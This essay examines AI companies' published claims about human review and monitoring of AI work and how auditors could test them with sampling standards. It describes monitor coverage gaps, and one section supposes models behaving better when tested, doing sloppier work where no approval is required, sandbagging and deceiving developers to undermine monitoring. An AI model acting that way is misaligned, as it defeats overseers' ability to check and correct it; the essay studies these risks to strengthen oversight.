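Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, and describes how software monitors the company's agents and passes a few cases to people. The details below are from a summary on a Chinese technology news site, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic also has Claude check every proposed code change before it merges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

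The sixth statement is from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). When agents used by OpenAI's researchers succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in over half of the cases.

The table's assessments are based on the information that accompanies the figure in each statement. A company with a "Not given" entry may still hold better records internally or explain more in a longer document.

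| Statement | Population | Evidence of completeness | Unit | What the person did | Selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google on AI-written code | New code that AI generated | Not given | Not given | "Reviewed", without a definition | None, since the claim covers everything | All of it, by implication |
| Google DeepMind on code changes | Code changes, period not given | Not given | One code change | Steered or contributed | Not given | About 88% |
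| Anthropic on work led by Claude | AI research and development, August 2026 | Several kinds of internal record, no test given | A type of task | Supervised, without a count of checks | About 15,000 sampled tasks | 26% led by Claude |
| Anthropic on monitoring | Agent transcripts that software flagged in a week | Not given | One transcript | Reviewed, without a definition | Highest priority first | About 50 of 100,000 |
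| OpenAI on interventions | Successful tasks of four to eight hours, over six months | "Most, but not all, usage" | One task | Intervened at least once | Tasks with a clear outcome | Over half |
| Anthropic on its automated reviewer | Every proposed code change | Not given | One proposed change | Nothing, since Claude does the check | None, since the claim covers everything | Would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents |

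None of the six gives a review coverage figure that an outsider could recalculate. Most were not meant to, because the companies published them to show how fast AI is taking over research or how well their monitoring works. They become misleading when a reader treats them as evidence that people check the output.

### Steering, intervening and reviewing

Google DeepMind's 88% figure has a clear unit, the code change, but it does not measure review. A person can steer an agent with instructions, or write a few lines of the change, without reading the finished version. A person may also have read and approved all of the other 12%. The figure is therefore consistent with almost any level of review.

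Unless the two Google statements cover different parts of the company, they are consistent only if review does not count as steering or contributing. If developers reviewed all AI-written code and review counted as a contribution, people would have contributed to every change, not 88% of them. The 88% is more useful as a measure of automation than of review. If it fell to 60%, readers would learn that agents were doing more work alone, but not whether people had stopped checking that work.

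Google's statement about AI-written code is much closer to a review claim, and it implies full coverage, which makes it easy to test. A single AI-written change that nobody reviewed would disprove it, while a random sample of 299 changes, all properly reviewed, would support coverage of at least 99%. An outsider would first need a definition of review, because Google's announcements since 2024 have variously described engineers as reviewing, accepting or approving the code, and an engineer can accept or approve a change without reading it.

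OpenAI's statement has the narrowest population of the six, and OpenAI is unusually open about the statement's limits. It says its usage figures leave out some agent activity because the tools its researchers use change so quickly. It also says that an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and that the success rates cover only tasks with an established outcome, excluding uncertain cases.

Those exclusions could change the result. Suppose 600 tasks succeeded, 150 failed and 250 had an uncertain outcome. If people intervened in 330 of the successes, the intervention rate would be 55%. If all the uncertain tasks had succeeded without intervention, the rate would be 39%, and if they had all succeeded with it, the rate would be 68%. OpenAI does not give the number of uncertain tasks beside the figure, so readers cannot calculate this range. Tasks with uncertain outcomes may also be the ones that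 most need a person's judgement.

An intervention differs from a review too. A researcher may correct an agent after an hour and never read the final result, or may read all of it, find nothing wrong and have no reason to intervene. A falling intervention rate could mean that agents are making fewer mistakes or that researchers are noticing fewer of them. The figure is suitable for OpenAI's purpose, which is to show that agents still need a lot of human steering on complex tasks.

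The same post also reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour, or nearly 25 hours of agent activity for every eight hours of a person's time, counting eight hours as a workday. This ratio is a better indication of how hard close supervision has become. A researcher who only watched agents in real time would see less than a third of their activity. People can read a record faster than an agent produces it, and often need to check only the result, but they are unlikely to be following every step.

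### What the 26% measures

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development has the most detailed method of the six. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

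The ratings use a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5 by August. More than 90% was at least collaborative, meaning AI worked alongside people or took a larger role.

Anthropic drew on several kinds of record, which reduced the risk of missing tasks that appear in only one of them. Work that none of them recorded would still be absent. A list based on July's work would also miss any kind of task that began in August, the month the estimate describes. New kinds of work may be more or less automated than old ones, so the direction of the error is hard to guess.

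The meaning of "26% of the work" depends on how the categories are weighted. Suppose Claude leads 98 of the 378 most detailed categories, which is 26%. If those 98 are small jobs that take up a tenth of the staff's time, Claude leads 10% of the work by hours. An outsider would want the weighting stated next to the figure.

The outsider would also want people to rate some of the categories, because Claude may misjudge its own contribution and a second Claude model may make the same mistake. Anthropic could ask staff to rate 100 randomly chosen categories without seeing the AI's ratings, then publish how often the two sets of ratings differed. If they rarely differed, readers could put much more trust in the AI's other ratings.

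Even a perfect rating would not measure the quality of supervision, because AL4 describes who does what. A supervisor could fit the description whether they read everything or nothing. The estimate supports a conclusion about how Anthropic divides work between people and Claude, but it is weak evidence about how many of Claude's results anyone checked.

Anthropic reported an earlier survey in December 2025. Most of the 132 employees who responded said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of their work to Claude, and that using it generally involved active supervision and validation. The unit was the employee, and the answers were self-reported. This result can't be combined with the 26% to show a trend because the questions were different, and an employee might let Claude lead a task without being willing to delegate it fully.

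### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic's monitoring figures come closest to describing a control over agents' actions. One system, which is software and so doesn't count as human review, checks actions before agents carry them out and can block them. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that this system had blocked about 0.002% of them, or one in 47,000, according to IT之家. That is at least 21,000 blocked actions in the month.

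A second system examines what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and human reviewers receive the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000.

The share of all agent activity that people see is unclear, because the published numbers can be interpreted in at least two ways. Anthropic says that between one and two in every thousand pieces of agent activity are flagged as needing further review. If a piece of activity is a transcript, 100,000 flagged transcripts a week imply a total of 50 million to 100 million, of which people read one in a million or fewer.

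If a piece of activity is instead a single decision, a billion decisions in August is about 226 million a week, and the system would flag between 226,000 and 452,000 of them. Spread over 100,000 transcripts, that is two to five flagged decisions in each, which is plausible. The total number of transcripts and the share that people read would then be unknown. Anthropic could resolve the ambiguity by stating what it counts as a piece of activity.

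The low share does not make this a poor control, as the earlier example of an AI checker showed. But the software selected the 50 transcripts because they looked worst, so reviewers cannot tell from them how many serious cases are among the transcripts that people do not see.

Anthropic could use an elusion test to check for serious problems in the transcripts that its software flagged but did not escalate. If people also read 50 of these a week, picked at random, they would have read 300 after six weeks. Even if they found no serious problems in that sample, there could still be nearly 1,000 a week among the rest, so the company might want a larger sample. It would need a separate sample of the transcripts that the software never flagged.

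Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the figure of 50. A company could truthfully write that "people review the highest-priority cases" and leave readers to imagine a much larger number. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. These evaluators could check whether the monitor receives every agent's transcripts, which nobody can judge from the totals.

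### AI systems as reviewers

By design, Anthropic's automated code reviewer checks every proposed change before it is merged. An outsider could test this as an automated control by confirming that engineers cannot disable or bypass it. However, the automated checks are not evidence that a human reviewed the changes.

This is the only one of the six statements that includes a measure of how many faults the check finds. According to The Next Web, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. If it caught a third of all serious faults, it would miss about 667 of every 1,000.

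That projection is unreliable, however, because the test used an unusual set of bugs. Each had already been missed by the checks in place at the time, so they were probably harder to find than most, and the reviewer may catch more than a third of ordinary faults. The set also excludes every fault that has not yet caused an incident. The result supports the narrower conclusion that the tool adds something to Anthropic's earlier checks, which may be the most useful thing for a company to know when deciding whether to install one.

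Other companies also use AI to check AI-written code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code that those same agents had written. Only 14% said their organisations had clearly defined standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

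If the 14% is roughly right, an outsider could not test the review claims of most of these organisations, because nobody has defined what counts as a deviation. The survey's sampling unit is the respondent, so several answers may describe the same company. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if readers think that human review is failing.

The survey also suggests why definitions might loosen. Half of the respondents said the number of proposed changes per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. If the number of changes rises by 25% and reviewers have no more time, they have 20% less time for each change, even though review coverage can stay at 95%.

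Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), and Anthropic's coding team says nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in their head. A reviewer there may be able to judge whether a change does what it should, but will find it harder to foresee its effects elsewhere in the program.

One proposed change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, so a company that counted reviews instead of changes could greatly overstate its coverage. The team also names a control it does not yet have. Auditors value such admissions because they show where to look first, and companies seldom make them publicly.

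### Clearer statements about smaller populations

Some of the best reporting covers much less work. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a single agent run at Google. The agent worked unattended for 11 hours, looking for ways to speed up a program with about 205,000 lines of code and nearly 17,000 automated tests. Google shipped two of its optimisations, and human reviewers rejected four others.

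The post says which run it covers, what the items were and what reviewers decided about each. It also counts the rejected proposals, which a report on merged changes would omit. If the agent made only those six proposals, people reviewed 100% of them and rejected two-thirds. The rejections show that reviewers could stop a change and did so, which neither of Google's company-wide statements shows.

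Google chose to publicise this one run for a product launch, so its rejection rate cannot be projected to other runs. But a company could publish the same few facts for 50 runs picked at random each quarter, and the results would support a conclusion about all of that quarter's runs.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. It states the product, the unit and the period, which most claims about review do not. It found that in a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. Planning happens before the work exists, so this finding cannot show whether anyone checked the result. A similar study could count the sessions in which a person opened the edited files before accepting the changes.

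### Audit firms' own use of AI

Audit firms also use AI tools, and their documentation rules already require more than most of these statements provide. ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, requires the auditor to record who performed and who reviewed each piece of audit work, the dates of both, and the extent of the review. The PCAOB's equivalent, AS 1215, also requires the names and dates. These rules apply whatever tools the auditor used.

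Suppose an audit firm's AI tool reads a client's 500 property leases and extracts the rent from each. A junior auditor runs the tool and a manager reviews the resulting spreadsheet. If the file recorded only a name and a date, it would show one reviewed document, whether the manager had compared all 500 rents with the leases or none of them. An inspector could learn much more from a record of how much the manager checked, such as "compared 60 rents, picked at random, with the signed leases". That record corresponds to the part of the model definition that specifies what the reviewer opened.

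Neither standard requires the firm to list everything its AI tools produced. An inspector can see from an audit file who reviewed the lease spreadsheet, but cannot calculate from the files what share of the firm's AI output anyone reviewed. Staff may also have used a chatbot to draft a memo that appears in the file under their own names. The standards organise records around pieces of audit work, which suits their aim of supporting an audit opinion. To publish the share of its AI output that was reviewed, a firm would have to compile the population of outputs separately, perhaps from the tools' usage logs, and check the files for a review of each one.

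## What a report on AI review would have to state, and the objections

The case for applying audit rules to AI review rests on three premises:

1. A statement that people reviewed some share of a company's AI work is a claim about a set of items.
2. Nobody can support a claim about a set without defining the set and showing that the list of its items is complete enough for that claim.
3. A company that publishes a figure should be able to support it.

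A company should therefore define its AI work, and show that its list of that work is complete enough, before it gives a percentage. This does not mean that a company must publish a percentage or have people review anything.

A company can avoid the first premise by describing a rule. A reader could check the claim "Our policy requires a second engineer to approve every AI-written change" by reading the policy. Auditors also distinguish between whether a control is well designed and whether people carried it out. "People review our AI's code" could describe the rule or what people did, and most readers will probably assume the second.

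The second premise rests more on arithmetic than on accounting, because a percentage can't be more certain than its denominator. The third is a judgement about how companies should behave. The law enforces that behaviour for published accounts, but rarely for figures about AI review.

| Objection | What it disputes |
|---|---|
| AI work is too varied for one rate | Premise 1: no single set is worth measuring |
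| AI work has no ledger and no money measure | Premise 2: companies cannot show completeness |
| AI models behave differently when they sense a check | Premise 2: a complete list is not enough if the checked items differ from the rest |
| Checking costs too much, takes too long or exposes secrets | Premise 3: the support is not worth its price |
| A tidy figure replaces judgement, and audits miss what matters | Premise 3: even a supported figure may mislead |

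### A model statement

Suppose the imaginary company adds its fifth team's 10,000 changes to its list. That team's system marks 7,000 of them as reviewed, so the list now has 50,000 changes, 45,000 of them marked. An outsider tests both the list and the marks. The company could then publish the middle column of this table.

| Line | What the company publishes | Where the line comes from |
|---|---|---|
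| Population | All 50,000 code changes merged from 1 July to 30 September 2026 in which one of our three AI coding assistants wrote at least one line, including urgent fixes | ISA 530 defines a population. The one-line rule and the merge date are adaptations. |
| Exclusions | 2,100 automatic updates to version numbers; code from personal chatbot accounts (number unknown); emails, data reports and all other output | Auditors may narrow a population. Publishing the counts is an adaptation. |
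| Completeness | An outsider picked deployed changes at random until 300 proved to be AI-written, and found all 300 on our list. The outsider also compared each team's AI spending with our provider's invoices. | ISA 500 and AS 1105 require evidence of completeness. These sources are adaptations. |
| Unit | One code change, as merged | ISA 530 requires units. The choice of unit is an adaptation. |
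| Reviewed | An engineer who neither wrote the change nor instructed the AI system opened every edited file for at least our minimum time, and approved the change before the merge | ISA 530's explanatory material calls for a clear definition of a deviation. The content is an adaptation. |
| Selection | After the quarter ended, the outsider drew 300 of the 45,000 marked changes at random, with a seed from a public lottery | ISA 530 accepts random selection. The public seed is an adaptation. |
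| Deviations | 5,000 changes have no review mark. Of the 300 tested, four had approvals below the minimum time and two had lost records. | ISA 530 requires auditors to count untestable items as deviations. |
| Result | People reviewed about 88% of the population, and at least 85% (90% confidence) | The estimate follows ISA 530. Publishing a minimum is an adaptation. |
| Limits | The figure does not show how many faults reviewers catch. It covers two versions of our AI model, because we changed versions on 1 September. | The standard for assurance on non-financial information, ISAE 3000, requires significant limitations where appropriate. |

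The 88% is calculated by applying the sample's 2% failure rate to all 45,000 marked changes, which leaves 44,100 real reviews. The minimum allows for chance in both samples. Six failures in 300 support an upper limit of 3.9% on false marks, so at least about 43,240 of the reviews were real. All 300 deployed changes in the other sample were on the list, which supports an upper limit of 1% on omissions, or about 500 missing changes. If nobody reviewed those, coverage is 43,240 out of 50,500, or just under 86%.

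The statement gives 90% confidence because each limit has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%. The calculation also assumes that changes the company had merged but not yet deployed are missing from the list at the same rate as deployed ones.

The third column shows that the audit standards supply most of the headings, but the company has to write nearly all the definitions itself. Two honest companies could fill in the table differently and get figures that can't be compared. Accountants had the same problem before they agreed on common rules for preparing accounts, and AI developers have no such rules for review.

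### Who could vouch for the statement

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) would apply to an accountant who checked this statement, because the standard covers assurance on information other than accounts. Such work involves at least three parties: the company responsible for the subject, the *practitioner* who checks it, and the intended users, such as customers.

Someone who is not an accountant can be the practitioner if they meet ethical, independence and quality control requirements at least as demanding as those for accountants. An accountant who knows little about software can bring in an expert but remains responsible for the conclusion.

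Before accepting the work, the practitioner has to decide whether the *criteria*, the rules the company used to measure its subject, are suitable. Here the criteria are the definitions of the population, the unit and "reviewed". ISAE 3000 sets five tests of suitability. One of them, completeness, concerns what the criteria take into account, not whether a list omits items.

| Test | What suitable criteria do | A rule that would fail |
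|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Produce information that helps users make decisions | Counting reviews of discarded drafts to reassure customers about finished software |
| Completeness | Leave out no factor that could reasonably affect those decisions | Counting reviews without regard to whether they came before or after release |
| Reliability | Let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results | "Reviewed with appropriate care" |
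| Neutrality | Produce information free from bias | A minimum review time chosen because it gave the best figure |
| Understandability | Produce information that users can understand | A single score that blends coverage, review time and number of comments |

The company can check reliability with little work by having two people apply its definition to the same 50 changes and counting how often they disagree. Reliability can conflict with understandability, since a definition precise enough for two strangers to apply is longer than most customers will read, so the company could publish a one-sentence result with the full table beneath it.

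According to the IAASB, vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. A phrase such as "meaningful human oversight" would therefore be unsuitable unless the company defined it. If the criteria are unsuitable and the company will not change them, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires the engagement.

The practitioner also chooses between two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the company calculated its 88% in accordance with its criteria in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong.

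A practitioner giving limited assurance may select fewer items and rely more on questioning staff. If they tested 25 marked changes and found no failures, the upper limit on false marks would be 11%, compared with 1% for a sample of 300 without failures. The practitioner's report has to state that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance, but a customer who sees only "independently assured" on a website will not know which level the company bought.

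Neither reasonable nor limited assurance corresponds to a number such as 95%. The IAASB considers the level of assurance in a limited engagement hard to quantify, and a confidence level covers only sampling risk. A company also cannot use limited assurance to get around a badly defined population, because a subject that is unsuitable for one level is unsuitable for the other.

### Proposals for outside audits of AI developers

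In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). According to Fortune (2026), the non-profit campaigns for outside audits on the grounds that AI companies should not audit themselves.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the institute's main proposal. Independent auditors with access to confidential information would verify leading developers' safety and security claims and compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. One such claim could be that people review an AI system's actions.

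The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on a single AI system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months, interview staff across the company and rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more. The upper two levels involve continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 the researchers considered the third level at least very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

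They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at that level assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Random selection from a complete list would replace part of the first assumption with evidence, at least for review claims.

The proposal also warns against "portfolio blindness", in which an audit correctly finds that a company's best-known product is well controlled but misses a riskier internal tool. Readers of such an audit have drawn a conclusion about a population the auditor did not test. The researchers therefore want auditors to assess the whole company instead of individual models.

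The US government has obtained a voluntary commitment along these lines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also committed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. They could define human review in those standards, but the published commitments don't require it.

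### What the laws require

No law discussed here requires an AI developer to publish the share of its AI work that people reviewed. Illinois comes closest, because it will require an outside audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, will apply the audit rule from 1 January 2028 to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance.

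The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material departures, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain the audit method and the kind of information examined. The Illinois General Assembly did not require the auditor to state a population, sample size or review rate. An auditor could write "we inspected a selection of records" and still satisfy these provisions.

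The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If that phrase covers the rules on sampling and evidence, auditors who sample will have to define their populations and test the lists they sample from. But those rules were not written for AI safety, so whether they apply is open to dispute. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests that the responsible Illinois agency could publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. It describes the accountability the law brings as real but modest.

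The Act also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer's framework promised human review of its agents' actions, an untested figure of 95% could become a legal risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

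Latham & Watkins note that California and New York have no equivalent to the Illinois audit. According to Cooley (2026), the laws in those two states and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, for example through risk assessments and incident reports. The EU Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, but a system can meet this design requirement even if those people seldom look at its output. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also covers how developers assess and manage risk, and does not set a review rate.

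Future rules may be more specific. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. One calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for organisations that verify AI developers' claims. The other creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. An accountant who wanted to vouch for the model statement in California might therefore have to register. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing scheme. The California working groups would be a natural place to agree on what "reviewed" means.

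### Too varied for one rate, and no ledger

An AI system might correct a spelling mistake, refund a customer and change a bank's password page within the same hour. A critic could say that a single review rate for all these actions averages things that have nothing in common.

The critic is right about a single company-wide rate. The solution is to report on several smaller sets, which ISAE 3000 allows. A practitioner may give separate conclusions on different parts of a subject, at different levels of assurance, and may cover only the parts for which suitable criteria exist. The imaginary company could report a rate of 88% for code changes with reasonable assurance and 4% for customer emails with limited assurance, and give no figure for its agents' other actions.

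Reporting separate figures makes it easier for a company to publish only the flattering ones. The IAASB tells practitioners to consider this risk before accepting assurance work that covers only part of a company's activities. Its example is a company that wants assurance on programmes with good environmental results but leaves out larger programmes with worse ones. A practitioner asked to vouch only for code review should therefore ask what else the company's AI systems do.

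The lack of a ledger is a more serious problem. Provider bills, deployment records and gateway logs can each reveal some omissions, but none is equivalent to double-entry bookkeeping. Brundage and colleagues propose a closer equivalent, *compute accounting*, in which the auditor compares a company's records of its computing use with the activities it has disclosed and looks for usage that the disclosures do not explain. They say this is technically hard and expect auditors at the lower levels to take such claims on trust. Compute accounting is also better suited to finding a large hidden training run than a few thousand missing code changes, which take comparatively little computing power.

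The second premise requires evidence of completeness, not a ledger. The imaginary company can get enough evidence for its code changes, but not for code that employees copy from personal chatbot accounts. The objection succeeds for that copied code, and the company should then give no percentage. The argument also implies this for any company that cannot support a percentage.

Without a money measure, practitioners also have no obvious way to decide which errors are material. An auditor can set a limit of $50,000 for an account, but reasonable practitioners might disagree about whether 6,000 unreviewed changes matter. ISAE 3000 leaves this to professional judgement. The company can narrow the disagreement by naming the changes it considers sensitive before the quarter begins and reporting their coverage separately.

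### Models that sense a check

An AI model may behave better when it detects that someone is testing it, so a good test result may not describe its ordinary work. This is a serious problem for tests of what a model can do, but it matters less when an outside reviewer samples finished work. A model cannot improve a code change it submitted in August when the reviewer selects that change in October, as long as the reviewer uses records that the model cannot edit.

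An agent could still do less careful work on projects where it can see that no person's approval is required. Of the company's 50,000 changes, perhaps 1% of the 45,000 marked as reviewed contain a serious fault when the agent submits them, compared with 10% of the other 5,000. That makes 450 faulty changes among those marked as reviewed and 500 among the rest. Coverage measured by the company's marks would be 90%, but reviewers would see only 47% of the faulty changes.

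The outsider can look for this pattern by examining 300 changes from each group. They would need the versions the agent submitted, before any repairs. At these fault rates, they would expect about three faulty changes in the first sample and 30 in the second, too large a difference to attribute to chance. A difference would not prove that the agent was reacting to oversight, since projects without required approval may be harder or less well tested. Either way, the company would learn that it was requiring approval where faults were less common.

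Sampling cannot reveal a fault that a model has hidden well enough to fool the outsider's expert too. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors at the second level of their framework should use access to the model's internal workings to investigate behaviours including *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. Illinois lawmakers' definition of a critical safety incident includes a model that deceives its developer to undermine monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

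### Cost, speed and secrecy

The tests behind the model statement take little time compared with the reviews themselves. At ten minutes each, 300 marked changes take 50 hours. If AI writes 60% of deployed changes, the outsider has to look at about 500 to find 300, which takes another 83 hours. If an ordinary review takes 15 minutes, the company's engineers spend about 11,250 hours a quarter on 45,000 reviews, and the tests would add just over 1% to that time.

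One objection is the cost of keeping good records. A company that does not log which files reviewers open has to build a logging system first, and that expense is much harder to justify for a firm with ten engineers than for one with 1,000. The small firm can publish its policy without a percentage.

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is more of a problem for tests of a model's abilities than for tests of a review control, because the method for checking whether an engineer opened a file stays the same when the model changes. The results still go out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions change.

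Weekly samples would reveal a shift in the failure rate sooner. With 25 changes a week and a usual failure rate of 2%, three or more failures in one week would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The company could therefore investigate within days if reviewers started to rush after a new model arrived.

Companies may object that outsiders would see their trade secrets. Readers of the model statement see only counts and definitions, but the outsider needs access to the code. The Illinois Act shows one way to arrange this. Under the Act, developers may require auditors to work on their premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, but they must give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit. Developers may also black out secrets in the published report if they describe what they removed and why.

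Technical methods may eventually reduce what outsiders need to see. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute ran evaluations on protected hardware, each keeping its material private from the other. The trial involved only small systems that were not in commercial use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed ways to produce evidence about AI systems, including confidential outside evaluations.

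Sampling customers' conversations makes user privacy harder to protect. To check whether a supervisor reviewed a conversation, an outsider may need only the log of who opened it and for how long, but someone has to read the AI system's answers to check whether they were right. A company could therefore get outside assurance on the share of conversations reviewed, have its own staff measure how often the answers were wrong, and state which figure the outsider tested.

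Privacy rules may also require the company to delete conversations after a few weeks. The outsider would then have to draw samples before each deletion. The company should keep a count of the deleted conversations and an identifier for each one, so that the outsider does not mistake deletions for omissions.

### Tidy figures and failed audits

Once managers track a coverage percentage, employees learn how to raise it. An engineer can open every file, keep each one on screen for the minimum time and approve the change without reading it. The log would record a proper review, and the outsider would count it as one. Coverage could then rise while reviewers caught fewer faults.

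The published figure could also shield the company from criticism. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could overlook the most consequential risks, or protect AI companies more than the public. A company sued over a faulty product could point to its assured 88%, although the statement contains no evidence about faults.

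Other industries show that checks can fail even when the stakes are high. Brundage and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and once in 2019, killing 346 people in total. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns, which a count of certificates would not have shown.

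The Boeing case is mainly evidence against self-certification, so it supports the use of outsiders. The energy company Enron is a better example for the sceptic because it had an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved its accounts and collapsed as a result. The Transparency Coalition cites Andersen to show how much auditors have to lose, but the case also shows that this risk doesn't always stop an auditor from approving bad accounts.

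Supervising auditors helps, but it doesn't prevent all deficient audits. Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. Financial auditors already have such oversight, yet inspectors found problems in about a third of the large networks' audits they examined in 2025. A finding doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong.

AI auditors would face additional difficulties. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that building AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to remains notoriously difficult. Brundage and colleagues also expect audits at the first two levels they define to be better at finding honest mistakes than deliberate fraud.

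These failures are a good reason to trust an assured figure less than its label would justify, but not to prefer an untested figure, which is open to the same errors and which nobody has checked. To justify that preference, a sceptic would also have to argue that assurance makes people less careful, which could easily happen. A customer that reads "independently assured" and cancels its own security test may end up worse off than one that never saw the statement.

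The company can reduce that danger by publishing an estimate of what its reviewers miss. If people review 88% of changes and catch half of the serious faults in those changes, 56% of serious faults get through. A customer who saw both percentages together would be much less likely to cancel the test.
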